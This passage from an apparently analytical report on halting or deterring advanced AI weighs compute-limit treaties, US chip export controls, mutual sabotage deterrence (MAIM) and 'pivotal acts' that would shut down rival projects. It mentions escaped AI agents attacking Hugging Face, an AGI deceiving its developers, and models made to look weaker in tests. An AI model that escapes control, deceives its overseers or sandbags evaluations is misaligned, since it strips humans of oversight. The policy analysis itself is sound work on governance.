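| Threefold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |
| Sixfold | 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | just over 2 hours |

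If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a model initially too large to train legally would fall below the reporting threshold after about four years. Governments could lower the limits, but the largest permitted cluster would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 chips to less than one within three years. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary homes and offices.

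MIRI proposes restricting research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In its draft, MIRI counts about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, a manageable number to monitor, but notes that far more people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A small group working on paper would be very hard to catch.

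Even an imperfect ban could help. If it reduced the annual improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, five years of progress would multiply what the limit allows by about 2.5 instead of 243. A sudden discovery could still make progress faster than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold gain by one estimate, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

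Plan A also aims to slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, and to finish before dangerous AI needs only ordinary hardware. Its underlying limit is on what AI can do, so it can tighten compute limits as algorithms improve. The danger is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss. If algorithms improved threefold each year for ten years, those chips, if they still worked, would be equivalent to almost 900 times the country's original stock. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that is plausible only if the plan greatly slows algorithmic progress.

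In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objected that publishing research would spread methods that make AI cheaper to build, and wanted penalties for sharing them. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments would support them. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn any dangerous method anyway, and either could use it secretly. The critic's plan would therefore protect against small groups much better than against the two governments. Publication would protect better against the governments, since the public might notice a danger that both wanted to ignore.

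Krueger's plan makes efficient algorithms less useful by leaving little hardware to run them on. If it removed 99.9% of the world's AI compute, algorithms improving threefold each year would make up the loss in a little over six years. They would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. One participant in the same discussion thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depended on compute. The plan gives governments more room for error about algorithmic progress than the other two plans do, but it requires more of them at the start.

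### Would a halt cost more lives than it saved?

Advanced AI might cure diseases or end poverty, so delaying it could lead to deaths. All three plans give up some of these benefits, although MIRI would let people keep using existing models and develop narrow medical systems. Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A would still bring a cure for cancer by 2035 and economic growth of more than 100% a year. This will convince only people who already expect AI to transform the economy very quickly. Others will think the plan delays ordinary medical advances to prevent an unlikely danger.

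A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from its first day, so that each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. That would justify a delay of almost three years, and a ten-point reduction would justify about 27. The case for delay is much stronger if future generations are counted, and weaker if safety research would achieve little in the extra time. The calculation leaves out any other benefits AI might bring to people alive today.

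Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This is a reason against a halt lasting generations, but a much weaker one against a ten-year halt.

### What happens when a pause ends?

A pause could make later AI development faster if chips and ideas accumulate while training stops. Suppose superintelligence is five years away, governments pause training for ten years, and the extra chips then reduce the remaining work to two years. Superintelligence would arrive in 12 years instead of five, but developers would pass through the most dangerous stage in two years, with less time to study each new model before building the next. Whether the pause makes people safer depends on what researchers learn about alignment during it and how much of that applies to the new models.

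MIRI's proposal would limit this by restricting chip design and algorithm research, and the council it would create could cap chip production. Krueger's proposal would leave hardly any chips to accumulate. Plan A would have the most difficulty, because it would allow huge new data centres. Kokotajlo says that if the agreement broke down, the world could be left with ten or even 100 times as much compute as before.

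His group's scenario addresses this by giving each country a reason to destroy its new chips if the agreement collapses. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could expect its rival to move in quickly, and would destroy its chips rather than let the other side take them. The group also considers switches that would let each country disable its rival's chips.

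Each leader would have to accept the loss of an enormously valuable industry just when hostility was greatest. The group's Thomas Larsen says building so many data centres is worthwhile only if rapid growth has large benefits, monitoring is reliable, and the chips really would be destroyed. If any of these is false, Plan A would be safer with far fewer data centres. A contributor to the project suggested such a version, with tight limits on chip supply and less effort to suppress algorithms, and thought it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

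The AI Futures Project prefers its own Plan A to a longer halt partly because it expects treaties to collapse. It cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted about 30 years, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two. But the START treaties lasted at least twice as long as Plan A would need, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. A long halt wouldn't necessarily fail, but governments should probably decide in advance how to restart safely, since they may have to do so at short notice.

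### Would careful companies and countries fall behind?

A law that covers only one country slows the companies that obey it while companies elsewhere catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates support an international agreement, but they don't show that national laws are pointless.

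Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. In 80,000 Hours, he argues that Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. One possible law would reserve 80% of a company's compute for customers and leave 20% for research and development. Unlike a voluntary promise, it would also cover reckless American companies.

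If he is right about China, a moderate American limit would shrink the American lead less than it seems to. But Chinese companies could still match existing models and then keep advancing alone. A limit that tightens only if China adopts a similar one would reduce that risk and give Chinese leaders a reason to negotiate.

### Would enforcement create a surveillance state?

American nuclear power plants have resident government inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without inspectors present. A similar rule for large data centres would affect a few companies and would not require officials to read anyone's private messages. Some critics call Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, but for large data centres this is an exaggeration.

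Restrictions on research are much more intrusive. Officials would have to judge which ideas were too dangerous to publish, interview people about their work, and punish those who broke the rules. Since 1946, the United States has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech. A ban on AI research would affect many more people, most of whom work on commercial products rather than weapons.

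If the research ban fails, smaller computers become dangerous and governments have a reason to monitor them as well. Someone who cares most about privacy might therefore prefer an early ban on a few kinds of research, or Krueger's proposal to remove chips, to a lenient agreement that ends with inspections of home computers.

Governments could also abuse the power to decide who may use large computers. They might deny chips to political opponents, or let their own security services train models that are forbidden to everyone else. MIRI replies that a race would be worse, because one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. That is a good reason to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the two most powerful states should each have a veto over everyone else.

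Plan A spreads power a little more widely by letting each country regulate its own companies and allowing several of them to reach the frontier. Countries other than the United States and China would still have little say. They might accept this in return for access to AI and a share of the profits, but those with strong AI industries would probably want a vote. Under any of the three plans, governments could make abuse easier to challenge by publishing inspection results and letting courts review refusals.

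### Would governments ever agree?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The British and American bills to ban superintelligence also lacked political will. A better treaty will not persuade leaders who think the danger is imaginary.

Supporters reply that governments often change policy quickly in a crisis and use whatever plan is ready. Britain's response to the summer's incidents partly fits this pattern, although ministers chose inspections over a ban. But in a crisis, governments with no tested way to verify compliance might also sign an agreement that is easy to break, or decide that they can't trust one another enough to sign anything.

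MIRI therefore proposes starting with steps that need little trust. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and track their own chips, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later accept binding limits. Each step would test whether the other side tells the truth before much depends on it. The drawback is that while diplomats build trust, companies keep training more capable models, and better algorithms make the eventual limits harder to enforce.

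Governments could begin with a national register of chip clusters and trials of monitoring equipment in a few data centres. All three plans require knowing where the chips are, and a register would not commit anyone to a halt. A government that waits until it wants a halt will have to find chips that owners bought years earlier and may have good reason to hide.

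## Could states stop each other's AI projects by denial, threats or force?

A government that fears a rival's AI project and cannot get an agreement may try to deny the rival what the project needs, threaten to sabotage it, or attack it. The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since 2022. No government is publicly known to have attacked another country's frontier AI project to slow it down, but several proposals depend on the possibility of such an attack.

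### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The rules restrict chips mainly by performance, so Nvidia designed slower versions that it could still sell to China.

In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the rules, agreeing to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For each type of chip, a seller may ship at most half as many to China and Macau as it ships to American users, according to the Federal Register. By May 2026 US officials had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports, but very few seem to have arrived. One reason was that Beijing told companies to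 avoid buying H200s unless they had to, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China to identify their users. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need extra licences because of the risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

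Congress may soon go further. In early December its leaders agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad |
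| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment too, and apply American rules abroad if they refuse |

Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as permanent. The bills are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

The American government has also used its licensing powers on AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The episode showed that the American government can interrupt its allies' access to AI almost as easily as its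 rivals' access.

### Do the controls slow China?

The controls have clearly limited China's hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

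Eye on China, however, reports that China met 41% of its own demand for AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020. This is consistent with low Chinese production, because a country that cannot buy many foreign chips will get a larger share of its supply at home even if its factories make few.

It is harder to show that the controls have held back Chinese models. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the original rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers get around a shortage of chips by making their algorithms more efficient. DeepSeek's success is good evidence of this, but it also suggests the first version of the controls was too lenient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*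 (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation, though companies can keep innovating and still be unable to make enough chips.

Export controls also have gaps. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why these gaps are hard to close. The controls assume that officials can tell who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and prevent banned customers from renting it, but they provide no way to do any of this.

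Suppose a chip shortage leaves Chinese developers with a tenth of their American rivals' compute, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. The Chinese developers could then train an equivalent of today's best American model in roughly two years. The delay would be longer if the shortage also slowed their research on algorithms, and shorter if they could copy American methods.

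Two years would be very useful if American companies spent them on safety. But the controls don't restrain those companies, which build the most capable models, and a larger lead may let them expand faster. Denial also uses up leverage. The Cipher Brief reports that Huawei's founder leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency. If they succeed, the United States can no longer offer chips in return for a treaty, and inspectors will lose the foreign sales records that would help them find China's data centres.

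### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power can safely let another build a superintelligence, because everyone may die if the builder loses control of it, and the builder can dominate everyone else if it doesn't. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets too close, and they expect that governments, knowing this, won't start one.

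They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. They claim it already exists, because data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Even then, spies and hackers might get in.

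A government could respond to a threatening project in several ways, which the paper arranges as a ladder:

| Response | Purpose | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what the rival is building | The spies misjudge how advanced it is |
| Covert sabotage | Slow the project without revealing who did it | The rival blames an accident and carries on |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupt the project and show resolve | The rival retaliates in kind |
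| Physical attack | Destroy data centres or their power supply | People die and a war may start |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten things unrelated to AI | The war spreads |

The last column is not from the paper, but the paper does acknowledge that the ladder is dangerous and suggests ways to make it less so. Governments should tell one another how they would respond to a threatening project, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes that threats might not deter, and agree not to fortify their data centres. That agreement would be modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike.

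Rivals also need to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they suggest that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections and adopt better verification. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets.

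### How strong does the threat have to be?

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when a government would be deterred. Let *d* be the chance that a rival detects its project in time, and *s* the chance that sabotage then works. Finishing the project brings a gain *B*, while having it sabotaged brings a loss *K*. If holding back costs nothing, the government holds back only if

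(1 − ds)B < dsK

which is the same as ds > B/(B + K). If the gain and the loss are equal, *ds* must exceed 0.5. With a 0.7 chance of detection and a 0.6 chance that sabotage works, *ds* is only 0.42. The government gains 0.58B − 0.42B = 0.16B on average by racing, so the threat fails.

Small changes can reverse the result:

| Situation, with B equal to K | Chance of stopping the project | Does the government hold back? |
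|---|---|---|
| One rival makes one attempt | 0.42 | No |
| One rival can try twice after detecting the project | 0.59 | Yes |
| Two rivals each make one independent attempt | 0.66 | Yes |
| One rival can try twice, but has only a 70% chance of daring to | 0.41 | No |

The cases with more attempts support the paper's claim that a project is in danger if any one rival finds it unacceptable. But *B* may be much larger than *K*, because a successful project might bring lasting dominance, while a failed one wastes money and time. If the gain is four times the loss, *ds* has to exceed 0.8. A rival could try to increase the loss by threatening things other than the project, but this would make a wider war more likely.

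A state that holds back also risks its rival finishing instead. Suppose the chance of this is 50%, and the rival finishing would be as bad for the state as having its own project sabotaged. If *B* equals *K*, *ds* must then exceed 0.75. Mutual threats therefore work much better if each side can check that the other has stopped too.

Leaders' beliefs about AI matter at least as much. Suppose a government thinks finishing its project carries a 30% chance of losing control, which would mean a loss of *B*. The expected gain from finishing falls from *B* to 0.7B − 0.3B = 0.4B. With *K* still equal to the original *B*, *ds* has to exceed only about 0.29, so the earlier value of 0.42, which was too low, is now enough. Convincing leaders that superintelligence might kill them could do more for deterrence than improving sabotage.

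### Would a government risk war to stop an AI project?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's project will destroy or subjugate its country, and an attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project permanently. The attack would reduce the risk by six percentage points. Attacking looks worthwhile if it carries a 2% chance of an equally bad nuclear war, but if that chance is 10%, attacking makes the country less safe. An attack that only delays the project achieves less, unless governments use the delay to reach an agreement or solve alignment.

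The threat is therefore most credible from leaders who are already very worried about AI, and most leaders do not seem to be. Companies in the United States and China openly compete to build more capable models, and neither government has publicly said that it would attack the other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. They may be right, but then the lack of attacks so far is not evidence that deterrence works.

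MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack on its territory. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, against a country that has attacked nobody, based on an estimate of what that country's computers will soon be able to do. Leaders would probably hesitate to order such a strike, and their rivals would know this.

MAIM's proponents think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want governments to get better at disrupting AI projects by hacking, which would make the threat more believable because a cyberattack is less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that developers may learn to resist hacking and other sabotage. States would then have only missile strikes left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better computer security, which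 almost everyone concerned about AI wants, could therefore undermine MAIM.

Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that developers under such a regime would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. Security may be roughly at this level today, since the RAND report that Anthropic cited found that nobody can yet keep out the most capable state hackers. However, spies who can get close enough to sabotage a model can often steal it instead, and a government that is behind might well prefer having a copy of the model to stopping the project.

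### Hidden projects, unclear red lines and better algorithms

Hidden projects are one of the main problems for MAIM. As with treaty inspections, the largest data centres would be easy to find, but smaller ones might escape notice. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage, supplemented by inspections that governments accept to avoid sabotage. Inspections help only if governments disclose most of their sites or rivals find them anyway, so this answer to the problem is convincing for the largest projects but weak for small ones.

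Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. The authors most fear a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. But AI already does part of this work, and even Anthropic struggles to judge how far its own models can automate AI research. A foreign intelligence agency would know much less, so it might set the line too low and attack a harmless product, or set it too high and act too late.

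The paper proposes that governments agree on an escalation ladder in advance. This would clarify how they would respond to a violation, but not what counts as one. They could instead set a limit that inspectors can measure, such as the amount of compute used in a training run, but they would then have agreed on much of a treaty.

Algorithmic progress is a more lasting problem. Destroying a data centre does not destroy what its researchers have learned, and if training comes to need much less computing power, they can continue on hardware that is easier to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could still work when development needs fewer chips or is spread over many sites, but they call the idea speculative. *Against racing to AGI* reasonably concludes that deterrence might slow AI for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

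Covert sabotage could also backfire. Damaging a rival's training run might leave the rival with a model that was still powerful but less well aligned. A government might also blame a foreign power for an ordinary failure at one of its companies. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard attribution could become. If escaped AI agents broke into a foreign laboratory, that country's government might wrongly believe that someone had sent them.

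Of the risks that critics raise, escalation would have the worst consequences. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and low under an internationally agreed halt. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that clear warnings and remote data centres would limit the damage. These measures would help, but they require rivals to cooperate closely while preparing to attack each other.

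### Backing a treaty with force

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known case for force in *Time* magazine in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause, which he considered far too little. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a system for tracking every advanced chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike. In his view, they should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the ban, and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it.

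Yudkowsky's reasoning depends on his belief that a superintelligence built anywhere with current methods would kill everyone. If so, one country outside a treaty could cause everyone's death even if all the others obeyed it, and avoiding a war with that country would not make any government safer. Many readers took the essay as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that he was describing law enforcement by states, which would warn everyone beforehand, and that any country could avoid an attack by not building the data centre. He opposed attacks by private people.

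The argument is valid if the danger is nearly certain, but much weaker at lower probabilities. Someone who thinks a banned training run has a 1% chance of causing extinction should not accept a 5% chance of nuclear war to prevent it. A limit set cautiously low, as MIRI's is, would also ban many training runs that are almost certainly harmless. Bombing a data centre for slightly exceeding such a limit would be very hard to justify.

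Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, propose force only as a last resort, after sanctions and visa bans. The coalition they propose would first offer countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that refused to join. As long as a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, an embargo would usually stop a small country well before anyone considered an air strike.

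The United States and China could together threaten almost any other country. Force would be least credible between the two of them, where it would matter most, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Plan A tries to deal with this by placing each country's new data centres within its rival's reach. The United Nations Charter has a similar gap. It forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The Council could approve action against an outsider if none of its five permanent members objected, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

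Countries keep many agreements because they gain from them and want others to keep them too, so Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". A threat of force is more useful against a government that would cheat if it could do so safely, but only if inspectors can prove the cheating.

### Did force and pressure stop nuclear programmes?

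On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Supporters of the strike say it denied Saddam Hussein a source of plutonium and that he still had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it.

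Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, went further in 2011, arguing from Iraqi sources that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no organised weapons programme before the attack. Afterwards Saddam began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, with far more money and staff, and it had made considerable progress by the 1991 Gulf War. The strike removed one route to a bomb and may have delayed Iraq, but it also seems to have made Saddam more determined to get one. The programme ended only after a war and years of intrusive inspections.

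Stuxnet, a computer worm that reporters and researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, disrupted the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. American officials told reporters that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a security researcher, disputed this in 2013, noting that Iran's output of enriched uranium grew during 2010 and that discovering the worm helped Iran fix its weaknesses. A state can therefore sabotage another's project without starting a war, but any delay to Iran seems to have been short.

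Sanctions on Iran had larger effects, and scholars still disagree about them. American and European restrictions on oil and banking roughly halved Iran's oil exports in 2012. Supporters credit this pressure with bringing Iran to the 2015 agreement, under which it removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. Critics reply that Iran built most of its centrifuges under sanctions, going from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. They also say that talks succeeded only once the United States stopped demanding that Iran give up enrichment altogether. After the United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran enriched uranium to far higher levels than before. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, which suggests that sabotage and sanctions had not solved the problem.

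A large AI data centre is easier to find than a hall of centrifuges, and AI advances so fast that even a two-year delay could be valuable. But Iraq's reaction is a serious warning. If a rival state bombed a company's data centre, the company's government might take over the work, move it to secret military sites and shut out independent safety researchers. The project might then be slower but more dangerous, and without inspectors inside, rivals would struggle to tell when it had become a threat again.

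Iran made its biggest nuclear concessions in 2015, when the other side combined pressure with a demand Iran could accept and offered relief from sanctions in return. A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project by threats would need to offer a similar deal. It would have to say exactly which work must stop, accept inspections of its own laboratories too, and let the rival buy chips for permitted uses as long as the rival complied.

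## Should one AI project be used to stop the others?

Governments may refuse to sign a treaty, and threats between them may fail. Some people have therefore proposed that the first project to build a powerful AI system it can control should use that system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A company might do this, or the United States might do it after winning the race to superintelligence.

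Advocates of stopping other AI projects with a single action call it a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky first defined the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference to the world a billion years later. In one of his examples, which needed no force, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 190 years to work on alignment for every week that passes outside. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suggests that most people picked up the term from context after 2020 without reading the definition. They now usually use it to mean shutting down other AI projects.

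### Why might one safe AI not be enough?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that weaker and weaker groups will become able to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Even if all the large developers held back, they would only delay this. A careful company could keep its own AI too weak to be dangerous, but that wouldn't stop a careless rival six months behind from building a dangerous one.

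Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that the first developer must use its AI to do something big enough to stop the others. His usual example was "burn all GPUs", which means using tiny machines designed by the AI to destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. He said he did not advocate this, and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required because he thought any act that would work was too politically unacceptable to propose.

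Yudkowsky also argued that no weaker measure would work. If people could stop every dangerous project without AGI, he reasoned, they could do it now. They can't, because their opponents are about as powerful as they are and don't want to stop. An AI able to overcome those opponents would have to be powerful enough to kill everyone if its developers had aligned it badly. He therefore dismissed ideas such as using AI to improve public debate. But opponents can change their minds. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved AI agents that were far from superintelligent, yet it helped persuade British ministers to seek powers over AI companies. Those powers would fall far short of a permanent halt, but the episode shows that weak AI can change what governments are willing to do.

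An engineer who joined the debate online doubted that even a superintelligence could act quickly enough. Thinking of a design is a tiny part of building a new machine, and a chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory. Competitors and the company's own government would also notice if a company built a huge, strange factory. Even Stuxnet, whose makers knew what equipment they were attacking, damaged only a fraction of it, and a pivotal act would have to reach nearly every AI project in the world. Another participant answered that the AI could design machines that copy themselves, as living cells do. The engineer replied that someone would still have to make the first one.

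### What would the plan do to staff and rivals?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He imagined an organisation that intended to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking, destroying hardware, running propaganda campaigns or making threats.

A project that planned to stop the others would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. These people would find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions would stop wanting to help them. As the team grew, its members would know one another less well, and a newcomer who questioned the plan might look like a traitor. If the project got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes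 and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, since they might take the AI and use it against the company.

Rivals would learn of the plan when employees changed jobs, and would then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and to take more risks to finish first. Nobody has tested these predictions on a real company. The one about rivals seems especially likely to be right, because researchers move between frontier developers so often that a company could hardly keep such a plan secret.

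Critch then turned to an argument he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

He agreed with the first two statements, except that he thought the world, not the first group, would be allowing the other projects to continue. The third does not follow, because the need to stop other projects doesn't determine who should stop them or how. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders could help regulate everyone.

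Critch wanted humanity to have a way of disabling computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AI escaped onto the internet, but he objected to AI companies planning to build it themselves. Using an AGI to disable the hardware would add another danger, since the AGI might be deceiving its developers.

One commenter also questioned the second statement, arguing that a safe AI might protect people from unsafe ones by developing vaccines, deterring attacks and helping governments cooperate. The commenter later conceded that a careful project may progress more slowly and lose its lead.

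### Is there anyone else to do it?

Commenters who defended pivotal acts said that Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. They imagined a world like the present one, in which most organisations don't take the danger seriously, and argued that telling people the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. One wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Yudkowsky challenged Critch to first get governments to ban gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), which he thought should be vastly easier.

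In a follow-up, Critch proposed a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change. In his example, they make the internet much more secure and install devices that disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the result would be a world dictatorship. He said he had used a frightening example himself to be honest about how frightening any real version would be. Another participant asked what an American system would do if it detected a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would be wrong.

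Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't make it gentle. But unlike a surprise attack, a process that countries have agreed to lets them object to the design and correct mistakes. The treaty proposals discussed earlier also answer some of his questions, such as who inspects and how members punish violations, without relying on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky later turned to advocating a worldwide ban, and in 2023 MIRI began moving from technical research towards policy.

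Force and politics may also not be the only two choices. One commenter described a trade-off in which the more political support a group has, the less powerful its AI needs to be.

Whether to attempt a pivotal act depends heavily on how likely an existential catastrophe is without one. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of working, a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 10% chance of producing a permanent tyranny and a 30% chance of changing nothing. If the risk is otherwise 90%, the attempt cuts it to 47%. If the risk is otherwise 10%, the attempt raises it to 23%. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI for this purpose if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting those odds is reasonable only for someone who shares his near-certainty that everyone will die otherwise.

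### A US national project

In the state version, a government rather than a company stops the other projects. In the scenario Barnett and Scher describe, the US government takes control of American AI development by nationalising companies, backing one of them or forming a partnership. It then uses AI to speed up AI research, tries to gain a decisive military advantage, and uses that advantage to stop dangerous projects abroad. Barnett and Scher oppose the plan but think the government is likely to try something like it.

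The government would first need a real lead and a way to measure it, which is hard because a foreign developer can make its models look weaker in tests. It would have to protect its models and algorithms from spies, absorb or close competing American projects, and limit what rivals could buy. After that it would have to avoid seven kinds of failure:

| What the project must do | How it could fail |
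|---|---|
| Stay ahead | China overtakes it |
| Keep dangerous abilities from spreading | Terrorists obtain an AI that helps them make biological weapons |
| Avoid war | A rival threatens a nuclear attack or sabotages the project |
| Keep making progress | It needs more compute than the country has, or automated research stalls |
| Align its AI | The problem is too hard, or staff rush an easy one |
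| Gain a decisive advantage | Even a superintelligence can't prevent nuclear retaliation |
| Govern itself | Leaders seize power, or fear of abuse stops anyone from using the AI |

If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding all seven. The real chances would not be independent, since careful leaders would help with several problems at once, but the calculation shows how hard it could be to avoid all seven.

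Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious groups as high under light regulation and low under a national project. They rate the risks of war and permanent bad government as medium under light regulation and high under a national project, and the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. These are the judgements of people who want a halt, but the trade-off they describe is plausible, because tight government control would keep models from terrorists while alarming other countries.

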